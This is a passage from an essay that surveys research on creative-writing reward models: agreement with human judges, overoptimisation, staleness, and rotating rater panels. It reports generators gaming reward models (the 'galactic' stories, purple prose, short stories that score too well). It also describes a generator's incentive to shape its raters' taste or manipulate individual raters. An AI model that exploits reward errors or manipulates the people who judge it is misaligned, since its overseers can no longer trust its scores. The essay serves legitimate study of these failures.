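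*Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study from ByteDance's Seed group and collaborators, reports much lower agreement. Its test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 pairs of texts written by twenty language models, in English and Chinese and across eight genres, from poetry to promotional copy. The researchers discarded responses with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear violations of the prompt, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths were not too far apart. Four standard reward models, which output a score directly, agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time on average. Fourteen chatbots used as judges averaged 53.9%.

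Part of the difference comes from the models' training. Fein and colleagues trained theirs on votes from the same forum that supplied the test. The four standard models in *Beyond Correctness* had no such training, and Nvidia designed one of them to grade mathematics. The pairs in *Beyond Correctness* were also harder to tell apart, because the screened chatbot texts were all at least competent. Forum stories vary widely in skill, and Fein and colleagues dropped pairs with similar vote counts. The judging criteria differed too, since forum readers vote for what they enjoyed and the annotators applied a rubric.

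A reward model trained on stories can still misjudge them. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a Bradley–Terry model at Alibaba on story comparisons and tested it on 500 pairs that professional screenwriters had judged. The model agreed with the screenwriters only 54.1% of the time. But language models had supplied many of the training labels, so the low figure may partly reflect differences between those labels and the screenwriters' preferences.

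*Beyond Correctness* concludes that reward models mainly learn to detect objective errors. It contrasts the 52.7% average with scores of about 95% on RewardBench, a general test that emphasises safety, factual accuracy and following instructions. The contrast is suggestive, but the two tests use different tasks, texts and judges. The length matching is also loose, since the winning English texts vary three times as much in length as the losing ones. Two reward models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error, but leaving one of them out raises the average only to 53.5%.

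The study also emphasises swings between genres, with one model scoring 18.2% on Chinese poetry and another 81.8%. Nearly all the scores in that genre are multiples of one-eleventh, so it probably contains about eleven pairs. The two models would then have judged two and nine pairs correctly, and with so few pairs, luck could account for much of the difference.

### Story reward models from 2026

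A *generative* reward model writes an analysis before it gives its verdict. The three that *Beyond Correctness* tested average about 65% agreement over both languages. *Beyond Correctness* credits the design with 81.8%, which is one model's result on the English pairs. In LitBench, by contrast, adding written reasoning lowered agreement from 78% to 72%.

Li and colleagues obtained a clearer benefit. They started with more than 4,000 pairs of stories that screenwriters had judged, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to analyse each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. They kept about 1,400 analyses in which Gemini gave the same answer both times and agreed with the screenwriters, and trained their own model to imitate them. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on new pairs where several chatbots all agreed. The finished model matched the screenwriters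 on 68.3% of the test pairs, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet, the best chatbot they tried.

That improvement also led to better stories. Li and colleagues trained two generators with the same method but different reward models, and the one trained with the generative reward model won 62.7% of comparisons against the one trained with the Bradley–Terry model.

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on a harder task, picking the preferred story out of four. Its benchmark has 1,133 such sets. Four language models ranked most of the stories and people checked the rankings. Where the models disagreed strongly, people ranked the stories themselves. GPT-4o, the best existing judge, scored 66.3%, and four of the eight existing reward models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Existing models did worse when the correct answer was a human-written story competing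 with machine-written ones. A generator trained with such a reward model would get higher scores for sounding less like a human author.

Xia and colleagues trained their own model, StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs, and its better version scored 75.0%. The labels came from several places:

- About 6,000 pairs compare human stories by how many people had read them on a literary website.
- In about 30,000, the preferred text is a human story and the rejected one is a language model's deliberately damaged rewrite.
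- In about 10,000, two language models continue a story, and the preferred version comes from the one that could see the human author's continuation.
- In the rest, a little over half, one language model wrote both stories and another chose between them.

The researchers checked the assumptions behind the rewrites and the continuations on 20 samples each. Only about 6% of the labels directly record what readers did, so as an anchor, StoryReward would mostly preserve language models' judgements and an assumption that human writing is better. It might still select good stories, but a developer could not call its scores pre-exposure preferences.

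| Reward model | Where the training labels came from | Test | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench model | Reddit votes | 2,480 pairs from the same forum | 50% | 78% |
| Li and colleagues' generative model | Screenwriters and agreement among chatbots | 500 pairs that screenwriters judged | 50% | 68.3% |
| StoryReward | Mostly language models | One story out of four, 1,133 sets | 25% | 75.0% |
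| Four standard models | Not specific to creative writing | 1,800 screened pairs | 50% | 52.7% |

The percentages are on different scales. If choices among four stories follow the many-item Bradley–Terry rule, 75% corresponds to about 90% on pairs. This result may reflect the benchmark as much as StoryReward, because language models helped label both the training data and the test.

### Surface features

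In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly reward models and chatbot judges respond to five superficial features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to ordinary questions to strengthen one feature while changing as little else as possible. Three people then judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature. The models' choices contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Across the five features, the strength of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices but at −0.12 with people's.

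The training data contained hints of the problem. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of two answers used jargon, annotators picked it 54.4% of the time. Training can amplify this small preference. If a reward model learns it exactly and a developer trains a generator that initially uses jargon in half its answers, the formula above gives a new share of 85% when $\beta$ is 0.1.

Fine-tuning the reward models on pairs that marked the exaggerated answer as the loser reduced the contradiction rate from 39.4% to 32.5% and the models' excess preference for exaggerated answers from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

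These were informational questions, and fiction has its own surface signs of quality. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a small story generator on scores from a chatbot with a detailed rubric. Models trained on the rubric's positive qualities, such as voice and atmosphere, consistently produced purple prose. Very short stories also scored too well because they gave the judge fewer sentences to fault. The researchers deducted points for overwrought language and scaled down the rewards for short stories. They had avoided a trained reward model partly because its training data becomes less relevant as the generator's output changes, but the rubric also needed repairs once a generator had trained on it.

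### Overoptimisation

The 78% agreement was measured on existing stories. Training searches for new stories with the highest possible scores, and these are disproportionately ones that the reward model overrates. The highest-scoring draft out of a thousand probably has some real merit and a score inflated by error. With more searching, the error can account for more of the score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this without asking people for new judgements at every step. They let one reward model, the "gold" model, stand in for human judges, trained other reward models on its choices, and optimised against those. The gold score first rose and then fell as the output moved further from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, their results fit the curve

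$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\gamma\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ depend on the size of the reward model and of its training set. The curve peaks where $\ln d=\alpha/\gamma-1$ and returns to zero where $\ln d=\alpha/\gamma$. So a generator that moves about 7.4 times as many nats as the best stopping point has lost everything it gained.

A KL penalty did not improve this trade-off in their experiments. At any given distance, the generator scored higher on the trained reward model with the penalty, but its gold score was not measurably better. These results suggest that the penalty helps stop a generator before it goes too far, but doesn't make the movement it allows any safer.

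Direct alignment, in which developers adjust the generator directly from the comparisons without a separate reward model, does not avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for length changed the trade-off but did not stop the decline, and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more heavily on length.

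More comparisons do help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled a large set of possible responses whose true quality follows a bell curve, and proved that the average gain $\Delta$ over the original generator satisfies

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $K$ is the budget in nats, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The best of $n$ random draws from a bell curve lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above the average. Since $M$ comparisons can cover at most $2M$ responses, they can't identify anything better than the best of $2M$ draws.

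LitBench has 43,827 training pairs. Ten times as many would raise the ceiling set by the data by about 10% if every response suited every prompt, and by about 23% if only one response in a thousand suited a given prompt. The safe budget grows just as slowly, by roughly 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons on general chat prompts, including code and mathematics. It explained 97–99% of the variation. Their gold judge was a 70-billion-parameter reward model, so the experiment shows how well smaller models recover that model's scores. People who disagree with one another may be harder to model.

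### Galactic stories

In October 2026, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues ran the procedure on fiction in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They used the frozen LitBench reward model to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open language model, on 12,414 of the forum's prompts for 200 steps. At intervals, another language model, GLM 5.2, graded 96 new stories on the 22 criteria of EQ-Bench, a creative writing test scored from 0 to 100.

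The reward model's score kept rising, while the EQ-Bench score peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By then almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. The share of the generator's written reasoning texts that named the Reddit forum also rose from 1% to 59%, although the reward model never scored them.

The falling grades suggest that the individual stories became worse. Selection by an accurate score could also fill the output with one theme, as it filled the earlier image runs with aeroplanes, but that would not lower the grades, because EQ-Bench grades each story separately. The grades came from one language model, and no human readers judged the results.

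Baldo and colleagues also trained a second generator with a changing list of penalties. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 read 32 stories with their scores and looked for bad habits that the reward model was rewarding. It could add one habit to the list each time, and a smaller model then checked every new story against the list. The reward became

$$r_t(x,y)=r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)-\lambda\sum_{j}h_j(x,y)$$

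where $h_j$ is 1 if the story shows habit $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and each habit cost $\lambda=0.5$ points. The list came to include circular dialogue that only sounds profound, heroes whose powers grow to a cosmic scale, sceptics who are won over at once, sentimental epilogues and garbled fragments of text.

The second generator peaked at 62.1 on EQ-Bench and ended at 60.5. Late in training, the frozen reward model gave the unpenalised stories an average score of 12.19 and the penalised ones 10.93. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap of 1.26 means readers should prefer the unpenalised story about 78% of the time, yet the unpenalised stories scored nearly five points lower on EQ-Bench. The same model had proposed the penalties and graded the stories, which could favour the penalised generator. In a parallel experiment on counselling conversations, two other judges confirmed the advantage,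 but no other judge checked the fiction results.

A reward model's test accuracy gives little warning that a generator will exploit its errors. In the counselling experiment, Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on examples of the habits they had found. Its accuracy barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, and a new generator exploited mostly different errors.

A reward model can also do harm by leaving something out, such as whether a text follows instructions. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a writing reward model at Tencent on 200,000 human-labelled comparisons. They give the example of a request for an advertising slogan of at most 15 words that begins with "X", where a slogan that broke the rules scored 9.0 and one that followed them scored 8.9. Training a generator on this model alone raised its score on a writing benchmark from 6.14 to 7.05 in the results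 table (the text gives 6.35), but its accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 83.36% to 80.41%. When they added a separate check for broken instructions, both measures rose above their starting values.

### Image generators

In theory, the KL penalty prevents a generator from producing anything that the original model could not. Han and colleagues show that this protection can disappear when training image generators. The generators they study turn random noise into a picture in small steps. Calculating the exact probability of a picture takes too much computation during training, so developers use the error in predicting those steps instead. The usual method, FlowDPO, lowers this error for the preferred picture and raises it for the rejected one. Raising the error pushes the generator away from the rejected picture but doesn't ensure that it produces another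 realistic picture instead.

A training step provably takes the output outside the original range whenever any part of the change points out of that range. The damage is easiest to see when the reward is narrow. A reward for legible text inside a picture covers only the text, so the rest of the picture can visibly deteriorate. With a reward for overall appeal, the pictures may still look good, and people may not notice that the pictures have moved away from what the generator originally learned.

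Han and colleagues' remedy adds a term that keeps the generator able to reconstruct the preferred pictures. In a toy problem, a weighted version of this method scored 0.899 on a strict quality measure, while FlowDPO scored 0.629. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the weighted version improved the average of four image metrics by 16.0%. These scores were all computed automatically and don't include judgments from an audience.

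### Fixed errors

Freezing the reward model prevents the generator from changing the preferences it is trained to satisfy. Readers might come to like ornate prose after a thousand ornate stories, but a frozen model scores stories the same way throughout training. Because the scale stays fixed, a developer can also directly compare scores from the first and last training steps.

A frozen reward model's errors stay fixed too. A reader who has seen the word "galactic" in ten stories will probably be tired of it by the eleventh, but a frozen model that scores one story at a time rewards the word as much in the eleventh as in the first. Every later generator trained on that model can exploit the same mistake, although a developer who has found it once knows where to look for it.

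A developer can deduct points for known mistakes and leave the reward model frozen, as Baldo and colleagues did, but somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake. GLM 5.2 wrote one penalty for a climactic twist that reveals hidden heroism, although twists were among the things Reddit readers had voted for.

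## How a fixed measure of taste ages and what refreshing it does

Even a reward model that matches readers' taste perfectly on release day becomes inaccurate when their taste changes. *Staleness* is the resulting gap between an anchor and present taste, which is 1.05 points in the running example. A developer can close the gap by collecting new judgements, but by then the readers may have spent months reading the generator's output.

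### The size of the lag

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model at Google DeepMind of people whose AI assistants learn their values and also influence them. It concerns social values, not art, and no people took part. But it contains the parts that matter here: a person who changes, a measure that follows, and an influence running back from the measure to the person. For one user the equations are

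$$\dot V = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda(V - M)$$

$V$ is what the user values, $M$ is the assistant's estimate of $V$, and $E$ is the set of values that would best suit the user's surroundings. For fiction, $V$ is readers' present taste, $M$ is the anchor, and $E$ is the taste that everything else in readers' lives is pulling them towards. At each step, the anchor moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards readers' taste. The generator, trained on the anchor, pulls their taste a fraction $\alpha$ of the way back towards the anchor, and other influences pull it a fraction $w$ of the way towards $E$.

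Suppose $E$ moves in a straight line at speed $v$. Eventually the readers and the anchor move at that speed too, each trailing by a fixed distance. The anchor's speed is $\lambda(V-M)$, so

$$V - M = \frac{v}{\lambda}$$

The pull of $E$ on the readers has to supply their speed $v$ and also cancel the generator's backward pull, which is $\alpha v/\lambda$. Setting $w(E-V)$ equal to the sum gives the readers' own lag:

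$$E - V = \frac{v(\alpha+\lambda)}{\lambda w}$$

At the default settings of $v$ = 0.002, $\alpha$ = $\lambda$ = 0.1 and $w$ = 0.05, the anchor trails the readers by 0.02, and the readers trail $E$ by 0.08. Without a generator, the readers would trail $E$ by only 0.04. If the anchor learns ten times more slowly, at $\lambda$ = 0.01, the distances grow to 0.2 and 0.44. On the scale Tomašev and colleagues use to convert distance into lost well-being, a lag of 0.08 lowers a user's well-being by about 1% of the maximum, and a lag of 0.44 lowers it by about a third.

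When the anchor is fully frozen ($\lambda$ = 0), the readers' lag behind $E$ never levels off. They move at only $w/(\alpha+w)$ of the speed of $E$, so they fall behind by a share $\alpha/(\alpha+w)$ of all further drift, which is two-thirds at the default settings. The anchor also looks fresher than it is, because the generator's pull keeps readers close to it. After $E$ has moved a whole unit, a survey would find readers only about a third of a unit from the anchor, whereas without the pull they would be almost a whole unit away.

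Continued use of an assistant is not evidence against staleness either. In the model, people use an assistant less as its estimate drifts from their present values, but their own distance from $E$ doesn't affect how much they use it. At $\lambda$ = 0.01, they still use it 82% of the time, although they are 0.44 behind $E$.

Slow updating also delays recovery from a sudden change. By the same equations, the slowest-fading part of the gap halves every 14 steps with no generator, every 32 steps at the default settings, and every 217 steps at $\lambda$ = 0.01.

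The surroundings may slow down as well. Literary culture consists partly of what readers already like, and Tomašev and colleagues have a version in which $E$ is drawn towards the population's average at a rate $\kappa$. Its speed falls to

$$\frac{v}{1+\frac{\kappa}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}$$

If $\kappa$ equals $w$, the culture moves at half its outside speed when there is no generator, at a third of that speed with a generator at the default settings, and at a twelfth when $\lambda$ = 0.01. A developer could then find little staleness because the old anchor had helped to slow the whole culture down.

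These figures depend on $E$ moving in a straight line. The simulations mostly use steps of 0.002 in random directions. These steps partly cancel out, so the equations give a typical lag about a tenth as large. The model also treats every movement of $E$ as one that people would benefit from following, which Tomašev and colleagues list as a limitation. It also assumes that the generator pulls readers towards the anchor, but a generator that exploits a reward model's errors may pull them towards "galactic".

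### How fast taste moves

A step in these equations could be a day or a decade, so how long an anchor stays useful depends on how fast taste changes in practice.

Some literary standards have moved very slowly. Underwood and Sellers (2016), in *The Longue Durée of Literary Prestige*, gathered 360 volumes of poetry that selective British and American periodicals had noticed between 1820 and 1919, almost all of them in reviews. They compared these with 360 volumes picked at random from a digital library. A statistical model that saw only how often each volume used 3,200 common words could tell the two groups apart 79.2% of the time. When they trained models on a single quarter-century and tested them on the whole century, accuracy averaged 76.8%. (The century includes the training quarter, so accuracy on the other three was probably a little lower.)

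The reviewed poets used more concrete and darker words, while the obscure ones wrote more about homes and valour and used "we" more often. One list of words worked for both Byron in 1821 and T. S. Eliot in 1917, although Underwood and Sellers had expected to need a new model every twenty years.

However, later volumes of both kinds scored higher than earlier ones, so a model trained on poems from 1845–69 rated poems from the 1870s as more likely to be reviewed than the poems it had learned from. Poets were moving toward the kind of writing that already carried prestige. A fixed pass mark would have let through more poetry each decade, although the ranking within a decade stayed roughly right. A reward model that aged like this would still be useful for choosing between two new stories, but less useful for deciding whether either was good enough.

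This is somewhat encouraging for frozen anchors. But a review, even a hostile one, is a coarse mark of distinction from editors, and it doesn't show what readers enjoyed. Poetry itself also changed a good deal over the century, and no generator was producing thousands of poems to the editors' specifications.

Refreshing an anchor with its original raters may understate how much a culture has changed. *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture* (Underwood, Kiley and colleagues, 2022) studied 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999. Of the variation that time explained, 54.7% was better explained by the author's year of birth than by the year of publication. Writers did change during their careers, but much less as they got older. If readers are similar, the original raters' new answers will miss much of the change that younger readers bring.

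Individual judgements can shift within days, although part of this is noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The 404 people they analysed had each completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that were shown twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to these six 6–20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard.

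People can change their answers without changing their preferences. Someone who gives their usual answer 90% of the time, and never changes their mind, will still disagree with themselves on 18% of repeated questions. These random slips are as common on the first day as on the tenth, so they can't make a trained model steadily worse. Keswani and colleagues therefore trained a model of each person on one session and tested it on the later ones. For the 153 people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both least stable, errors increased with time in three out of four cases. The increase was smaller for everyone else.

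Some people's choices seem to have changed within two weeks, though the reason is unclear. Many participants relied on fewer features of the patients in later sessions, which could mean they had worked out what mattered to them or were tired. The choices were about kidney patients, and taste in stories may be either more stable or less.

### Tiring of a machine's style

Readers might tire of a generator's habits much faster than they abandon a literary standard. Chatbot users, at least, have become harder to please. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. It included only votes on models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a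 month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that appeared often in both years, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

A change in who was voting does not explain this. The share rose by 1.90 points a month among voters whom Chen and colleagues could follow for at least a month, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Yet the ranking held steady, with no trend in the stronger model's share of the decisive votes in 2024.

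A reward model trained on pairwise choices would not have reflected the change, because readers could come to find both stories unacceptable and still prefer the same one. To detect such a change, a developer has to let readers answer "both are bad" or ask them separately whether each story was worth reading.

Chen and colleagues think that better models raised people's standards. People may also tire of a particular manner, and there is some evidence of this from conversations with chatbots. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment in which 1,996 people rated how engaging and likeable a chatbot was after each conversation. A chatbot that sought a relationship with its user was appealing at first but became less so with continued exposure. Emotional conversations also lost their initial advantage,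 by about 0.2 points per session on a 100-point scale. A developer who kept using the first week's ratings would have continued to reward warmth even as people enjoyed it less.

Stories may be different. In an experiment reported in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), almost everyone enjoyed stories by language models more than stories by people, including participants who judged the models' stories kitschier. One group preferred the model's story 80% of the time when they thought it was the kitschier one. These are immediate reactions, though, and a reader who enjoys one sentimental ending may not want to read many of them.

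Writers seem to have moved towards machine-like style and then away from it. In *Writing in Symbiosis*, Doshi and Li (2025) measured how much easier a text was to predict for a recent language model than for one trained only on writing from before 2022. By mid-2023 this measure had risen by 23% in Discord messages and 15% in computer science papers. It then fell from its peak by 18% in the messages and 12% in the papers, which would put both within about 1% of where they started.

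Doshi and Li interpret the fall as writers avoiding habits that had gained a bad reputation. That is plausible, but people who avoid a style for fear of being accused of using AI may not dislike reading it. The recent language model was also frozen, so writing from after its training data ended might look less machine-like simply because it was new.

None of these experiments followed fiction readers through months of stories from one generator. The chatbot ratings give reason to expect some fatigue, but they don't show how soon that fatigue would make a fiction anchor misleading.

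### New judgements from exposed readers

Retraining the reward model on new comparisons can keep it current, but comparisons from the generator's own readers reflect the generator's influence. In the running example, the share preferring ornate stories rose from 45% to 70%. If a developer pools old and new judgements, the pool is evenly split when a fifth of them are new. With a larger share of new judgements, the retrained model rewards ornate prose, regardless of how much of the change the generator caused. Refreshing the model can therefore restart the lock-in that kept Bob supplied with conspiracy theories.

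The equations show how an anchor's original error can survive refreshing. Suppose that the anchor starts one unit away from readers' taste and that nothing else influences the readers, so $w$ = 0. The readers move towards the anchor while the anchor moves towards them, and the quantity $\lambda V + \alpha M$ never changes. They therefore meet at a point where a share

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\lambda}$$

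of the original error remains. At the default settings half of the error has become the readers' taste, and at $\lambda$ = 0.01 the share is 91%. In both cases the anchor ends up agreeing perfectly with its audience, and a developer could easily take this as proof that the refresh had worked.

Outside influences change the result. If $w$ is above zero and $E$ stays fixed, readers' tastes eventually return to $E$, and so does the anchor. Refreshing the anchor from exposed readers is therefore riskier when more of what they read comes from the generator.

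### When retraining reinforces its own errors

Retraining the reward model can fail even if the judges' preferences stay the same. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies the cycle in which a generator produces texts, judges label them, the reward model retrains on the labels, and the generator trains on the new reward model.

As in ordinary overoptimisation, the generator moves towards texts that the reward model overrates, so most of the next round of labels are for those texts. By the time retraining has corrected their scores, the generator has moved to another kind of text for which labels are scarce. Retraining a small reward model to score one kind of text correctly may also make its scores for another kind worse. Gauthier and colleagues call a cycle that settles into low-quality, high-scoring output *alignment collapse*.

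They treat the cycle as a game in which the generator moves first and the reward model responds. A generator that took the response into account would maximise

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_{\phi}(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\; \mathcal I(x,y) \big\rangle$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the current score and $\phi$ is the reward model's internal settings. $\mathcal I(x,y)$ is how those settings would change if text $y$ counted slightly more in the training data, and $\bar g$ is the direction of change that would raise the generator's average score. The second term, which ordinary training leaves out, is therefore the effect of the current text on future scores.

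Their remedy, *foresighted policy optimization*, puts an approximation of that term back. When the reward model learns to predict a quality score $U(y)$ directly, the generator's reward becomes

$$r_\phi(y) - \gamma\,\big(r_\phi(y)-U(y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\|^2$$

An overrated text loses points and an underrated one gains them. The adjustment is largest where one new label would change the score most, and $\gamma$ sets its overall strength. True quality is unknown in practice, so Gauthier and colleagues also propose a *lookahead* version that replaces the correction with the latest change in the reward model's scores, $r_{\phi_t}(y) - r_{\phi_{t-1}}(y)$. If retraining has just lowered the score of one kind of text, that kind was probably overrated, and the generator should avoid it before the score falls further.

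They first tested the remedy on an artificial problem where they knew the true quality of every output. Ordinary retraining approached the best output and then drifted away from it, while the corrected version reached it. They then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, for 500 rounds and had another model judge its answers to 817 questions designed to catch falsehoods. Excluding ties, the version that used the true preferences beat ordinary retraining in 63.22% of comparisons. The lookahead version, the one a developer could use, won 54.63%.

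The second result is weak. The lookahead version won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. Its p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. The "true preferences" came from another frozen copy of the language model, which rated texts by how probable they were. No people judged the texts, none of which were creative.

The lookahead correction has a more serious problem when the generator changes its audience. It treats a rising score as a sign that the reward model had underrated something, but a score can also rise because readers have come to like what they were given. If the reward model in the running example retrains on exposed readers, the correction gives ornate stories an extra bonus proportional to their 1.05-point rise. A generator that looks ahead to its effect on the reward model would then have an incentive to influence the readers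 who label its work. The correction assumes that true quality stays fixed, and it seems safe only with judges whom the generator can't influence.

### Schedules, averages and old labels

A developer can refresh an anchor by replacing it on a fixed schedule, adjusting it a little at a time, or continually adding new labels to the old ones. The table roughly compares these methods using the equations of Tomašev and colleagues, with their default values for drift and influence. It assumes that all new labels come from the generator's readers.

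| Anchor | Distance from anchor to readers | Readers' lag behind $E$ |
|---|---|---|
| Moves 10% of the way at each step | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| New labels only, every 16 steps | 0.02 on average | 0.08 on average |
| Moves 1% of the way at each step | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| Equal average of all labels since release | Grows by a quarter of further drift | Grows by half of further drift |
| Frozen | Grows by a third of further drift | Grows by two-thirds of further drift |

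Replacing the anchor every 16 steps gives the same average lag as adjusting it by 10% at each step. It also keeps the scoring scale the same between replacements and lets the developer inspect each new reward model before any generator trains on it. But a fad that lasts five steps has about a one-in-three chance of coinciding with a replacement, and the anchor then preserves the fad for another 16 steps. An anchor that moves 10% at a time would absorb about 41% of the fad by its end and lose half of that within seven steps.

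A slower average absorbs even less of a fad, about 5% at a rate of 1%, and it also smooths out random inconsistency like that found by Keswani and colleagues. Cutting the rate from 10% to 1% reduces the effect of independent labelling noise roughly threefold, but makes the anchor ten times as stale. Keswani and colleagues note that giving recent choices more weight suits real changes of mind, while training methods that tolerate noisy labels suit random ones.

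Tomašev and colleagues suggest a variable rate, with faster updating when people are far behind $E$:

$$\lambda(t) = \lambda_0 + \eta_\lambda\,\|V(t)-E(t)\|^2$$

In their simulation, this helped after a sudden change. When they only weakened the assistant's influence for a while, its outdated estimate drew people back once the influence recovered. But nobody can observe $E$ directly, so a developer would need a substitute. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that rapid updating could cause oscillation. Their two basic equations can't oscillate at any positive setting, but they omit delays between collecting labels and releasing a new generator, which might cause oscillation.

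Keeping every old label helps in one of the two models and hurts in the other. In Gauthier and colleagues' artificial problem, training the reward model on only the latest 1, 50 or 500 examples did not reliably prevent collapse, but keeping every example brought ordinary retraining close to the best output. A larger reward model also largely prevented collapse, even with only 50 examples. Old labels helped because they were still correct and covered regions that the generator had left and might return to. When taste drifts, some old labels become wrong. New labels arrive at a constant rate, so they make up a shrinking share of the total, and the average falls further and further behind current taste.

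Mixing in a constant share of release-day labels doesn't solve this. Tomašev and colleagues analyse an assistant that is drawn partly towards its user and partly towards a fixed set of values. In their equations, if the two pulls are equally strong, the gap between the assistant and its user again grows by half of any further drift.

A developer can find out which old labels still hold by asking about some of the same pairs of stories in every round. The stories haven't changed, so a different answer must reflect a change in the judges or the way they were asked. Chen and colleagues did something similar with chatbots. They estimated each month's change in voters' harshness from votes on other models and subtracted it, which cut the average upward trend in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. For stories, the developer should also repeat some pairs within a single session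 to measure ordinary inconsistency. If the labels on jokes still held but those on ornate prose had reversed, for example, the developer could replace only the labels on ornate prose.

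## Rotating panels of raters who have not seen the generator's work

A developer can keep a reward model current without consulting the generator's regular readers by recruiting new raters for each refresh who have read little or nothing by the generator. The developer collects their comparisons, retrains the reward model and does not use those raters again. The new raters have lived through the same year as everyone else, so their taste is up to date, but the generator has had little chance to shape it. Fresh recruitment also brings in younger readers, whose preferences the original raters could not provide.

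With a rotating panel, the generator gains nothing by changing its audience's taste, provided that taste doesn't spread to the panel. It can still gain by using a single story to manipulate the rater who reads it, unlike the counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only for answers that nobody reads.

The main precedents are a music experiment, Google's research on advertising, and studies of people who take many surveys. None of them involved training a creative generator.

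### Music Lab's independent listeners

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) describes two experiments that Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran on Music Lab, a website that offered visitors free songs by unknown bands. Each of the 14,341 participants saw a menu of 48 songs. They rated any song they chose to play from one to five stars, and could download it. The software put a random 20% of participants in an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the others among eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

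Downloads were more unequal in every one of the eight worlds than in the independent group, and the same song could succeed in one world and fail in another. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. The best songs by that measure rarely did badly in the eight worlds and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A reward model trained on downloads from one world would therefore have learned, in part, which songs happened to get an early lead.

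The independent groups had 1,441 and 1,446 people. They played each song about 115 times on average, and the typical participant played only one.

To ensure that participants didn't already know the music, Salganik and colleagues started with 201 randomly chosen bands and removed 51 that had toured widely or had popular web pages. A student radio DJ and a music editor recognised none of the final 48. The researchers also excluded data from anyone who had heard about a song from a friend, and anything a participant did more than two hours after registering, when they might have discussed the songs. Browser cookies kept returning visitors in their original group and stopped people from the first experiment from joining the second.

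Music Lab only had to use obscure songs to get unexposed listeners. A generator's developer can't rely on new stories alone, because anyone who has read a hundred stories by the same generator is already familiar with its style.

### Finding out who has been exposed

The cheapest way to screen raters is a questionnaire, but some people report exposure they haven't had and others fail to report exposure they have had. Music Lab's survey included a band that did not exist, and about 14% of participants said they had heard of it, while another 2% said they knew it pretty well. A developer who rejects everyone claiming to know the generator would probably lose some suitable raters, and could estimate how many by including an invented generator in the questionnaire.

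People also fail to report real exposure. Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues (2015), in *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes*, had people complete the same 12 psychological tasks twice, with a gap of a few days, a week or a month. The average effect of the experimental manipulations fell from 0.82 standard deviations to 0.63, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant*, which adds that experience can alter results even when people don't remember it. With effects that much smaller, a researcher needs about 70% more participants to detect them equally reliably. Asking people whether they had taken part before did not identify everyone who had, as Chandler and colleagues warn in a passage that Boyes (2016) quotes in *Does using non-naive participants influence effect size in experiments?*

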